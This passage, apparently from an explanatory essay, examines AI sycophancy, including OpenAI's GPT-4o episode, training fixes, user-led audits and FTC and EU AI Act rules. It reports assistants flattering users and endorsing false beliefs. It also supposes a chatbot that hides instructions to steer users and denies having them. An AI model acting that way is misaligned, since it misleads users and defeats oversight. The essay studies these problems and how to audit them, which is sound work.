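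Sycophancy has causes other than user ratings, so removing the ratings wouldn't cure it. Yang and colleagues looked inside three open models for a pattern of activity linked to sycophancy. In each model, the four training datasets that triggered the pattern most strongly consisted of example answers, not ratings. This evidence is only suggestive, because triggering the pattern doesn't prove that the data taught the behaviour.

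### What developers have changed

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and users' long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. These changes make it less likely that users' approval will outweigh experts' doubts. But OpenAI still judges its own model, and before the April update it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o without testing for it.

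OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. By late 2025, some of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study were choosing a personality or writing their own instructions. One told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and reported that it now did. Such settings help people who already suspect flattery, but people who mistake agreement for accuracy have no reason to change them.

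Researchers have suggested changes to the training itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters, and making sure that the data doesn't reward agreement in the cases where users need correcting. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when an answer endorses a user's false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty, λ, is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before. In the earlier example, where agreeing answers scored one point above corrections, a penalty of one point would keep the model's rate of agreement at 30% instead of letting it rise to 54%. The method requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief only by what it leaves out.

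OpenAI also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT behaves by default. Consultation might work better than ratings because people judge a rule when no one is flattering them. People who said in Coelho and Hale's survey that they expected AI to be truthful might still press thumbs-up when a chatbot praises their business plan.

### When users find what experts missed

An algorithm audit involves querying a system repeatedly and drawing conclusions from its output, according to a definition cited in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). Experts carry out most formal audits, but *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that these audits have major blind spots because some faults appear only when people use a system in daily life.

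In a well-known case from September 2020, the PhD student Colin Madland, who is white, tweeted that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm favoured his face over that of a Black colleague. Other users spent the weekend testing the algorithm with their own pictures, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). Twitter had already examined the algorithm for bias, but its *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) explains that the company analysed it again after the complaints and published the results. Twitter later held a public competition to find more bias in the algorithm.

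Users can also audit a system more methodically if they have suitable tools. Researchers at Stanford built IndieLabel, which shows people where their judgments differ from those of Perspective API, a program that rates how toxic a comment is. Seventeen people without technical backgrounds used it in audits that took about half an hour each. They independently found the same sorts of problems as earlier expert audits, and used their experience to find others.

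Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, did something similar for generative AI. Forty-five users filed 164 reports, some about harms that others had overlooked, and professionals who work on such systems considered the reports specific enough to act on. The choice of auditors matters. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) cites evidence that communities can spot culturally specific harms that standard tests miss. It also warns that the crowdwork platforms that companies often use to recruit users may not produce the best results.

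These successes mostly involve faults that people could see on the screen, such as a badly cropped photograph or an insult rated as harmless. An assistant's aims are harder to check because a flattering answer can look reasonable to the person it flatters. Users could get around this by comparing answers. For example, two friends who disagree about gun control could each ask the same assistant for its opinion. If it sided with both of them, they would have evidence of flattery that neither could have found alone.

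Such comparisons matter more when assistants remember their users. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that most audits test systems with no memory of the user, and so miss harms that develop over several conversations. For example, someone might at first enjoy an assistant's suggestions of food from their own culture but later find them stereotyped. Cha wants users to be able to report harm as they come to recognize it.

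Cha's argument concerns harms that people can recognise themselves and feel bad about, such as the stereotyped suggestions. It doesn't cover sycophantic answers that please people but leave them with false beliefs. A reporting system that relies on users' discomfort would be more likely to catch an assistant whose flattery annoys people than one whose flattery they enjoy.

### What the law expects people to notice

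Under the US Federal Trade Commission's long-standing policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and to affect their decisions, whether or not anyone feels deceived. Concealing a sponsorship may be illegal even if every customer is happy. But the commission has to find out about the sponsorship, and customers who don't suspect it can't complain about it.

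Advertising rules also require companies to make clear which content is advertising. A label can protect people only if they see it and trust the sales pitch less because of it. In the bookshop experiment, the label had no clear effect on which books people chose.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Under the Act's timetable, that duty began on August 2, 2026. The notice is meant to keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, but it doesn't tell them what the chatbot is trying to do. In the British experiment on policy arguments, a similar label did not reduce the chatbot's influence.

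Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban doesn't depend on people noticing the manipulation or deception. A chatbot with secret instructions to push people into ruinous investments could fall under it.

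The ban is harder to apply to sycophancy. It covers a technique's effects as well as its objective, but if flattery emerged from training, a company could argue that it never purposefully adopted it. Many flattering answers would also not cause significant harm individually, even if millions of them together made people more sure of their mistakes. Perhaps for this reason, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which covers the GPT-4o update, examines where more oversight may be needed.

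### Teaching users or regulating companies

Some researchers think users can learn to oversee assistants. Noshin and colleagues propose that assistants teach new users about sycophancy and show them how to change the settings. Anthropic already advises people to use neutral language, ask for accuracy, rephrase questions, start new conversations, check other sources and talk to someone they trust. The DISARM experiment showed that live warnings can also help.

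The most promising lessons may be habits that work whether or not the user suspects anything, such as always asking for a comparison table before booking a flight. Other habits have downsides. One Reddit user advised people who feel unwell not to ask ChatGPT whether bananas are an allergen, because the question would lead it to warn them against ever eating one again. The user preferred to ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general. That avoids leading the chatbot but omits the symptom, which could be the most important fact.

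Others think the burden belongs with companies, auditors and regulators. Shi and colleagues want users to be careful too, but argue that the organisations behind an assistant should be accountable. They say that "the AI did it" is no defence under the AI Act or in cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission. Several of their interviewees doubted that users could do much. One said people can't avoid manipulation "if they don't even realize it's happening", and another said the only option was to stop using the model. Yang and colleagues add that developers tend to benefit when a sycophantic model keeps people engaged, while users suffer most of the harm.

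This second position is stronger for aims that leave no trace in the conversation. An auditor with access to a system prompt can read an instruction to promote an airline, but no amount of training would let a customer detect that instruction from a single answer. Regulators can demand access to the prompt, whereas a user can only ask the chatbot, which may deny having the instruction.

But companies and experts need users' reports. OpenAI's tests didn't prevent the release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and the company concluded that real-world use helps it find problems its tests miss. An auditor with a new account wouldn't see how an assistant treats someone who has used it for a year.

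Relying on those reports places a burden on users, and Cha warns that most of it could fall on people from marginalised groups. They would have to do more to explain what went wrong, and might not benefit from the repairs. They could also lose privacy, because showing that an assistant has misjudged them may require revealing what it remembers about them.
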